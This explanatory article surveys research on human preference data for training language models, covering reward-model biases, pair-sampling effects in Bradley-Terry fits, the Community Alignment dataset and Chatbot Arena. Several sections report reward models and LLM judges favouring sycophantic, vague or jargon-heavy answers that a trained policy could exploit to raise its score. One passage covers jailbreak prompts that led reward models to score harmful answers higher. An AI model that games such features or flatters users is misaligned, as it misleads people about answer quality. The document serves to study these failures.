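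Instructions to raters can also create such associations. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT later hedged even on simple questions, for example by listing several possible outcomes of firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

Oprea and Bâra found that reward models predicted raters' choices much better when given easily measured features of each answer: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. On a measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best result rose from just under 0.74 to 0.84. This improvement in predicting past choices doesn't show that raters chose answers because of these features, and a policy trained against such a model might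 more easily raise its score by changing them.

### Testing one feature at a time

In ordinary comparison data, a longer answer may also be more thorough, so when a rater picks it or a reward model scores it higher, it is unclear which feature was responsible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues separated such features by making pairs of answers meant to differ in only one: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness.

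To make a pair, a language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by filling it with technical terms. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites instead of using the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

Four reward models, all trained on a collection of public preference datasets called Skywork, disagreed with the majority of human judges on an average of 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They matched the human majority most often on lists, where people mostly shared the models' preference.

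Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and -0.12 for people. For a feature that is either present or absent in balanced data, these correlations would mean that the answer with the feature wins about 68% of the time with the models and 44% with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues write that the features were nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this compares only the size of the correlations. The signs are opposite, so on average the models favored features that people slightly disfavored.

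Both correlations come from the altered pairs, not from the training data. To look for the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have learned from these data to score both features higher, but the imbalance for jargon is small compared with the models' errors on it.

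Skywork is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because three commercial language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. The experiment is strong evidence that the reward models respond to these features differently from people, but weaker evidence about what causes the difference, because nobody trained a comparable reward model on data without the imbalance.

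Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether different training pairs could reduce the problem. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The original winner was still treated as the better answer, so no one had to choose again. They trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
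|---|---|
| Vagueness | -22.8 |
| Jargon | -17.1 |
| Length | -3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The large improvements for vagueness and jargon are convincing, but with only 100 human-judged pairs per feature, the small changes could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the two increases in disagreement, for lists and sycophancy, to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less. The answer with the feature always lost in the added pairs, which pushed the models toward lower scores even for lists that people would have found useful.

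## The same raters, a different set of options: a worked example

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed what their reward models scored highly by adding pairs of answers to the data. The choice of pairs can even determine which of two answers gets the higher score. An example with three answers and two groups of raters shows how.

### Three recipes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe, and a developer has three answers: a steak (A), a vegetable curry (B) and a lentil soup (C). Sixty percent of the raters rank A over B over C. The other 40% are vegetarians and rank B over C over A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, nobody gets tired, and the developer collects so many choices that chance doesn't affect the results.

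A therefore beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C every time. If the developer shows raters only A and B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's score 0.41 above B's.

Now suppose the developer shows all three pairs equally often and collects 100 choices on each.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
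| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The best-fitting scores now put B first, 0.30 above A and 1.55 above C. These scores imply that only 42% of raters would choose A over B, but 60% did.

The fit goes wrong because no set of scores can match all three results. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A's score would have to be 0.41 above each of theirs, which would make B and C equal. But B always beats C, which would require an enormous gap between them. The resulting compromise raises B's score and so gets the comparison between A and B wrong.

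### Where A and B tie

With the best-fitting scores, every answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which makes the tipping point easy to find. If the developer raises an answer's score slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to that answer's predicted wins minus its actual wins, and this difference is zero when the penalty is lowest.

Let A-B pairs appear w times as often as each of the other two pairs. Counting the A-C comparisons as one unit, A wins 0.6w against B and 0.6 against C, while B wins 0.4w against A and 1 against C. If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that each wins half of their w meetings and that both win the same share of their meetings with C. Call that share s. Then

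For A: w/2 + s = 0.6w + 0.6

For B: w/2 + s = 0.4w + 1

The left-hand sides are the same, so 0.6w + 0.6 = 0.4w + 1, which gives w = 2. For any other w, whichever of A and B has more wins has the higher score, because A meets C as often as B does. A has 0.2w - 0.4 more wins than B, so A leads when w is above 2 and B leads when w is below 2.

| A-B pairs for each A-C pair (w) | A-B pairs as a share of all pairs | Higher score | Gap | Predicted share choosing A over B |
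|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | B | 0.30 | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | Tie | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | A | 0.12 | 53% |
| 10 | 83% | A | 0.31 | 58% |
| A-B pairs only | 100% | A | 0.41 | 60% |

Nobody has to choose w deliberately. If a language model writes A and B twice as often as C, and the developer pairs its answers at random, A-B pairs appear twice as often as A-C or B-C pairs. If a later version of the model writes fewer lentil soups, the steak could therefore move ahead of the curry.

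A would beat either rival in a vote, but 40% of raters like it least, while B is everyone's first or second choice. A developer could reasonably prefer A or B, but pair sampling determines which one wins without anyone having considered the question.

### Adding a second lentil soup

Suppose w is 3, so A leads. The developer adds a near-copy of C, a lentil soup with a different herb. Raters treat it exactly as they treat C, and they compare it with A and B as often as they do C.

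Raters still compare A with B three times as often as they compare each of them with the first soup, but they now also compare each with the second soup. The effective w is therefore 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, and B takes the lead by 0.11. Comparisons between the two soups don't affect this because they involve neither A nor B. Adding the second soup has changed the winner without giving the developer any new information about anyone's taste.

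Voting theorists have long worried about this kind of reversal, since a party could try to change an election by nominating a duplicate candidate. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts the idea to reward models. It defines a method as robust to approximate clones if adding an answer changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount, provided the answer is similar enough to an existing one. The paper proves that the standard Bradley-Terry fit lacks this property, even when the data reflect the population's preferences perfectly.

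The proof uses three answers and three groups of raters, and gives every pair of answers equal weight. Each answer's total is the sum of its chances of winning. At first, a leads b by 1.59 to 1.50. After an exact copy of c is added, b leads a by 2.14 to 2.04. Sampling pairs equally therefore does not prevent a copy from changing which answer leads.

The proof shows that such reversals can happen, not that they are common. Procaccia and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of rater who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average score. When they added near-copies to the data, art scored highest. They tested only one prompt, with simulated raters, and draw no conclusion about how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.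 That depends partly on how similar the answers in real option sets are.

### The voting rule inside the formula

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the recipe example, the hidden context is whether the rater is a vegetarian. In other cases, it could be the day of the week, or whether the instructions asked for the most helpful answer or the least harmful one.

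With hidden context, the Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. With equal pair sampling, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%, so B comes first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern, where five people rank three colours. Red gets 7 points and blue gets 6, although three of the five prefer blue to red.

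The theorem assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, that the data are unlimited, and that each answer can have any score. A real reward model violates the third assumption because it has to score answers through features they share. The recipe example violates the first whenever w isn't 1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) replaces the first assumption by measuring each answer's chance of winning against opponents drawn the way the developer draws them. The paper shows that direct preference optimisation implicitly ranks answers by this chance of winning.

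Borda count does not measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The students who need the grant care far more about hearing of it, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

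It also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose the developer shows all three recipe pairs equally often, and the meat-eaters, who like the steak best, pretend to prefer the soup to the curry. The steak (A) still wins 120 comparisons, but the curry (B) drops from 140 to 80 and the soup (C) rises to 100, so the steak comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ranking does match the answers' average value to raters if raters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. The recipes don't meet this condition, because raters are deeply split on the steak but not on the curry.

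### If one set of scores described everyone

None of these reversals would happen if a single Bradley-Terry model described all the raters. Suppose 60% chose A over B and 60% chose B over C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, and under the formula odds multiply, so A should beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If it does, one set of scores matches all three pairs exactly, so the fit doesn't trade accuracy on one pair for accuracy on another, whatever the value of w. Pair sampling would then affect only how precisely a limited number of choices estimates each gap between scores.

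Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove this in general in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). If a Bradley-Terry model is true and the developer can fit it, unlimited data recover the right probabilities for every pair that raters compare, however rarely they compare it. If no such model is true, the model is misspecified, meaning that its formula can't describe the data. The fit then finds the closest match on average, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons, so the result depends on w.

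More data can't fix the mismatch. In a test with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues fitted scores to about 131,000 comparisons that followed the formula and to the same number that didn't. The scores came close to their target in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the comparisons followed the formula and 6.6 when they didn't.

They also show that precision depends on connectivity, meaning how well the comparisons link the answers to one another. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose questions. A model trained on the SHP dataset was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on Anthropic's comparisons. SHP's connectivity to the test questions was more than four times that of Anthropic's comparisons. The datasets differ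 in other ways too, so this is only modest evidence that connectivity caused the difference in accuracy.

The argument about precision is correct, but it depends on a condition that large groups of people are unlikely to meet. Raters can disagree and still meet it if they all waver in the same way, but groups whose members have different, stable tastes usually don't. A developer could check by asking many people to judge all three pairs among the same three answers (A, B and C), then testing whether the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. This check isn't possible with only one judgement per pair, as in most of OpenAI's data for InstructGPT.

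### How bad the chosen answer can be

A reversal matters little if the two answers are nearly equal in value, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much value people can lose. The paper assumes that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half of what was possible.

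The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people's choices follow their values. If someone picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. With that β and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues' upper bound for standard RLHF is about 5.5.

The penalty can make things much worse. The following numbers illustrate the construction in their proof.

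| Answer | Value to 95% of people | Value to the other 5% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Raters choose *a* over *b* about 70% of the time. Both options nearly always lose to *c*, but *b* wins 5.9% of those comparisons and *a* only 5.0%, because the minority almost always choose *b* over *c*. If *c* appears 99 times as often as either of the others, most of the evidence about *a* and *b* comes from comparisons with *c*, and *b* gets the higher score. If all three appeared equally often, *a* would score higher.

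If the starting model almost never writes c, the penalty keeps the policy from moving to it, and the policy has to choose between a and b. Because raters' comparisons included c, the policy learns to write b, which gives people about a quarter of the average value of a. Gölz and colleagues note that many copies of c would have the same effect as showing c more often.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the loss can grow exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently, the loss has no upper limit. Both results describe worst cases constructed for the proof, with a single prompt and unlimited data. The exponential result also requires that raters see a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model writes. They leave open how large the loss can get when the two mixes match, as they roughly do when raters compare a model's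 own recent answers. This is another argument for on-policy data, though it is not yet proven.

### Corrections and their costs

The easiest correction is to reweight the existing choices, which requires no new labels. With w at 3, the developer could count each choice between A and B as a third of a choice. B would then win, but only because the developer has decided that w should be 1, and a near-copy of any answer is still given full weight.

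Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They picture all possible answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies split the share that one of them would have had, so adding a copy hardly changes the result. The researchers prove that their method is robust to near-copies, and in the Paris test the scores stayed roughly the same when they added the copies.

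In the recipe example, this method ignores w because it uses the share of raters who chose each answer, not the number of times they compared the pair. The winner depends instead on the weight of the soup, and A comes first only if C has less than a fifth of the total weight. The result therefore depends on how the developer chooses to picture the space of possible recipes, which may be easier to defend than an accident of sampling.

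The proof also assumes that raters feel much the same about answers that lie close together. But software might treat two recipes as close even though one contains peanuts, which matters a great deal to someone with an allergy. The theory also needs many judgements of every pair, while a typical answer from a language model appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, but then the result also depends on the grouping.

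Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. One version can match all three recipe results almost exactly. B and C get narrow ranges, with B just above C, and A gets a wide range centred slightly higher than both. Because the model now fits every pair, w no longer changes the ranking. The developer still has to decide how to use the ranges to choose an answer. The steak has the highest average, but a developer who wants to avoid answers that some people might hate would choose the curry.

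The researchers tested the cautious approach on Anthropic's comparisons, which mix choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness. They used pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. The better of the researchers' two versions did so in 13% when it used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. When the two versions used average scores instead, both scored the harmful answer higher more often than the ordinary model did, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. With that scoring, however, a few strong objections can give a low score to an answer that most people want.

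A fourth proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores. The goal is a policy whose answers no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the method amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which *Jackpot!* also recommends. It always picks the steak (A), because A beats both rivals, and neither w nor a second soup changes this. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about 2.3 when β is 4.6, however the developer samples the pairs. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion.

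That guarantee assumes the developer knows how every pair would turn out. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs. Results are less certain for answers that appear in fewer comparisons, so the way pairs are sampled still affects precision. When preferences are circular, the method may have to choose among several answers at random. It also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, and in the recipe example it gives vegetarians the steak recipe every time.

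The developer could avoid that by recording who the raters are and training the reward model to use that information. The model would then learn one ranking for vegetarians and another for everyone else, and each would fit a single set of scores. But the developer would have to know in advance which differences between people matter, ask raters about them, and find out the same about each user. Each group would also supply only part of the data, so the developer would need more comparisons to learn every ranking equally well.

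## The Community Alignment dataset: options too alike to choose between

If every recipe on the screen contains meat, a vegetarian rater will still pick one, and the reward model will learn which meat dish vegetarians dislike least. Recording which raters are vegetarians doesn't fix this. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue that the same problem occurs with language models because their answers tend to reflect similar values. The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested the idea and then built Community Alignment, a public dataset with deliberately varied option sets.

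The Community Alignment paper gives the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the best of those four. Asking ten thousand more religious raters wouldn't help, because none of their choices would compare a secular reply with a religious one.

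### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

The team used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

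The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey had 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and each person saw 20. For each prompt, people chose among four short answers. Two came from opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the sets of answers varied along one of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and the opposite one 0, and the team averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

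Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged where each answer lay relative to the balanced one. It was right 80 to 91% of the time on answers whose position the researchers already knew.

People's scores centred on the balanced position and spread out in every direction. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Their answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers align with only 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model score.

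### How much of the gap is real

The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's score depends on very few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts are on the two dimensions. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. The average American's score is therefore based on five or six choices, or roughly three per dimension.

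Suppose people picked at random among the other three answers, and the lowest model scores lay at the midpoint of both dimensions. Three random choices have 27 equally likely outcomes, and 17 of those average 0.5 or more. The chance of reaching the midpoint on both dimensions is therefore (17/27)², or about 40%. A population with no consistent values could produce almost the same figure. The models' scores average over many more answers, so they vary much less by chance.

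People's preferences probably weren't random. In an exploratory study with about 200 participants per country, the team invited people to write the answers they would have liked, and the same two dimensions stood out. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a separate project in which 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. On some pairs, their votes were spread almost evenly over strong and weak preferences for either answer, which is hard to explain by indifference. But the survey's 41% doesn't separate stable values from chance. Checking whether a person's score on half of the prompts predicts their score on the other half would help distinguish the two.

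Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns more generally that estimates of excessive similarity between models can almost disappear when the analyst makes different choices. Jo's baseline is a statistical model of independent answers, not a survey of people, so the finding doesn't refute the comparison with human preferences, but it does show why the baseline needs as much scrutiny as the models.

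People in every country chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected from random picks: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave people two answers of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. Leaving them out is a sensible way to measure the spread of values, but it hides how many people were content with the model's default answer. When the team put the default choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country remained on the survival side.

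The evidence that option sets lack variety is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the survey scores. Across the models the team tested, an average of only 15% of four-answer sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one.

### Writing the answers together

Developers usually generate the answers that raters compare by giving a model the same prompt several times. The model draws each answer independently, so one secular answer doesn't make the next less likely to be secular. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four draws will include at least one about 15% of the time. Raising that chance to 60% would take about 23 draws, far more than a rater could compare.

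Raising the sampling temperature gives less likely words a better chance of being chosen. This makes the options differ in wording, but not necessarily in values. Zhang and colleagues compared several temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no consistent link between higher temperatures and a wider range of values. At temperature 1, they told GPT-4o four times that they were procrastinating and asked whether they could chat. All four replies began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

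Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It needs only a change of instructions:

1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt and asks for four responses that represent diverse values.
2. The model writes all four in a single output. By the time it starts the second answer, the first is part of the text it is continuing, so the instruction to be diverse makes a repeat less likely.
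3. Software splits the output into four answers and shows them to the rater as one option set.

The instruction doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value. One of GPT-4o's new answers to the procrastination prompt welcomed the break, and another suggested spending just five minutes on the task.

| How the model wrote four answers | Sets with a traditional answer | Sets with a survival-oriented answer |
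|---|---|---|
| Independently | 15% | 30% |
| Together, with the instruction | 60% | 53% |

Negative correlation can't explain all of this increase, because it only spreads rare answers over more option sets. If 4% of answers are traditional and no set contains more than one, they can appear in at most 16% of sets. Even if the percentage varies from prompt to prompt, spreading alone could raise the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to at most about 22%. The instruction must also make traditional answers more common, since at least 15% of all answers must be traditional for 60% of sets to contain one.

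### What a simulated rater could teach a model

To test whether varied option sets make preferences easier to learn, the team used prompts from PRISM, an earlier public dataset of conversations about values with 1,500 raters. They compared answers sampled independently from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that one Llama model wrote together as a set. GPT-4o replaced the raters and always picked the answer that best expressed one chosen value. The team trained models on these choices, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each trained model expressed that value more than the original model did.

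The table gives the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training with direct preference optimisation. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect.

| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
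| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The team ran 32 such tests across four methods, two model sizes and four values. Answers written together gave the highest win rate in 31 of them. The exception was the smaller model when it received examples of survival-oriented choices in its prompt, without any training.

The likely reason is that when four answers express a value equally, the judge's choice between them is arbitrary, so training on it teaches the model nothing about that value. Even the secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, became easier to learn once the option sets included contrasting answers.

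GPT-4o both made the choices and marked the results, but it did so for all three sources, which makes this less of a problem. The bigger limitation is that real raters also care about accuracy, length and tone. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a value when every choice follows it, but it doesn't measure how strongly real people's choices would reflect that value. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence for the remedy weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they tested only two value dimensions.

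Varied answers can also bring in unintended features. After seeing examples from the varied sets, one model began its answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". If answers announce their viewpoint, a model can learn the announcement along with the values. For Community Alignment, the team told the model to leave out such openings.

### Who rated the answers

The final version of the dataset, which Zhang and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, contains 233,319 comparisons. In each, a rater picked one of four answers, which gives about 700,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The team collected the comparisons in two periods in 2025, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

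| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | None | 2,582 |

Where ten raters judged the same set of options, a developer can see whether opinion is divided, although the share of ten people who choose an option will typically differ from the true share by about 15 percentage points. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

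The team asked raters to follow their own opinions instead of a company's guidelines. It removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. The remaining pool is broader than in most earlier datasets, but it isn't representative. All raters needed some English to read the instructions and write the required explanations. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The team also selected 2,215 raters whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match their countries' populations, but it could not balance this group by education. About three-quarters of the Americans in it had completed at least a post-secondary qualification.

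### Who decides what counts as different

An instruction to represent diverse values leaves the choice of values to the model. The answers to the procrastination prompt differ mostly over whether the user should work or rest, so a rater who wanted a funnier reply might again find them too similar. If the developer names the dimensions instead, the options reflect the developer's own theory of what divides people. Answers sampled independently aren't neutral either, since they reproduce the model's usual leanings. Inviting raters to write the answer they wanted, as the exploratory study did, is a better way to discover missing options, though it takes more of their time.

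*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that answers can differ in their values and still be alike in other ways. The team, which includes some of Community Alignment's creators, used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user, then compared chosen and rejected answers in three datasets.

| | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
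|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Community Alignment shows almost no overall preference for agreeable answers, partly because the answers in 70% of its pairs were equally agreeable, which gave raters no chance to show one. In the remaining pairs, the preference is still weaker than in the comparison data. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so the comparison can't show that varied option sets caused the difference.

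Deliberately varied answers also differ from those a deployed model would give, so a reward model trained on them may be poor at ranking the policy's own answers, which are more alike. Zhang and colleagues partly guard against this by including Llama's default answer in the first option set of every conversation. In later turns, the model writes all four answers together, and a developer could add ordinary answers from the current policy to those turns too. Showing traditional answers more often can also shift the fitted scores, as pair sampling did with the recipes.

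Other researchers have begun to use the dataset. *MixDPO* (2026) uses it alongside PRISM and Anthropic's comparisons to test a training method for groups with varied preferences. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) also test it in *PLURAL*, but they object that it covers few non-Western countries and mostly records preferences between generic chatbot answers, not the cultural values behind them. They built their own dataset by using language models to turn people's answers to international values surveys into artificial comparisons.

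When Agarwal and colleagues trained a Llama model on Community Alignment, its answers moved moderately closer to a published cultural profile of India, but no closer to Brazil's. In a blind test, people in India judged the model trained on *PLURAL* more typical of their country's values 62% of the time. People in Brazil did so 52% of the time, which could be chance. These results suggest that varied option sets won't necessarily produce a model that fits a particular country. They are less informative about whether the dataset captures differences between individuals. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey that people's scores varied widely within each country but hardly differed between countries, so a national average may be the wrong target for this data.

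## Votes and clicks from users: Chatbot Arena and the 2025 GPT-4o update

Zhang and colleagues could choose who rated answers for Community Alignment. Public websites and chat services can collect far more judgements by letting any user rate answers, but they can't choose which users do so, and many never do. In 2025, researchers challenged Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking built on users' votes, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' clicks.

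### From a visitor's vote to a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 as a university project, and a company now runs it under the name Arena. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two anonymous models. She can vote for either answer, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the models' names after she votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking.

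Chatbot Arena chooses which models visitors compare, but visitors decide what to ask and whether to vote. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to give each model, rather than each answer, a score. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 15-point lead wins 52%.

The site shows some pairs of models much more often than others. *Chatbot Arena* describes a correction that gives a vote less weight the more likely the site was to show that pair. Every pair then has equal influence, as with w = 1 in the recipe example, but each near-copy of a model still counts in full.

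The same paper tested a rule that picks whichever pair of models would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation based on real votes, estimating the models' scores to a given precision took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairs. The reduction was larger for the win rates of individual pairs, from 6,800 votes to 4,400.

### Who votes

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, an average of fewer than three each. Most are unlikely to have tired of voting, although a few may have voted many times. The voters were also unrepresentative of the public. The site's researchers expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models.

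To check the quality of the votes, the researchers had graduate students rejudge 160 battles. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Visitors agreed with them 73 to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of battles, and the two students did so in 87% and 89%. So visitors picked the right winner overall but understated its lead, partly because they missed factual errors. The check did not cover visitors who left without voting.

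### Publishing the best of ten scores

Arena also tests models before release. A developer can enter several variants under code names, see their scores privately and release whichever one it likes. Only the released model appears on the public leaderboard.

Suppose a developer enters ten variants, each with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. There is an 82% chance that at least one variant scores more than 10 points too high by luck. On average, the best of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so a developer who publishes only the best score can expect it to be about 1,315.

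| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The usual margin of error doesn't account for picking the best of several scores. A 95% interval around a single score misses the true value 5% of the time, but an interval around the best of ten scores misses it about 22% of the time.

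New votes shrink the excess because the released variant is as likely to be unlucky as lucky in them. If the site collects another 1,200 votes and pools them with the old ones, the average excess falls from 15 points to about 8. By 12,000 votes in all, it is below 2. If the site counts only votes cast after the release, the average excess disappears at once.

### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million battles. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. To find private variants, they collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the site's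 leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their maker.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants. Instead, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model in Chatbot Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

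In its published reply, Arena correctly objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the problem remains, because a developer who can publish either score will publish the higher one, and on a crowded leaderboard a few points gained by chance can move a model up several places.

The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues simulated the testing of many variants and reported inconsistent gains: about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. Arena pointed out that such figures depend entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores that typically vary by about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires about 65.

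In Arena's simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the score by about 11 points, and the gain shrank towards zero as more votes were added. The arithmetic behind the table gives about 14 points, so Arena's estimate is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

Visitors can also truly prefer some variants to others. Suppose the true scores of ten variants typically lie 20 points from their average, and the standard error is again 10. The highest measured score will then be about 34 points above the average. About 27 of those points reflect visitors' real preference for that variant, and about 7 are luck. Fresh votes would remove only the 7 points of luck. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good defence if other users want the same things as Arena's visitors.

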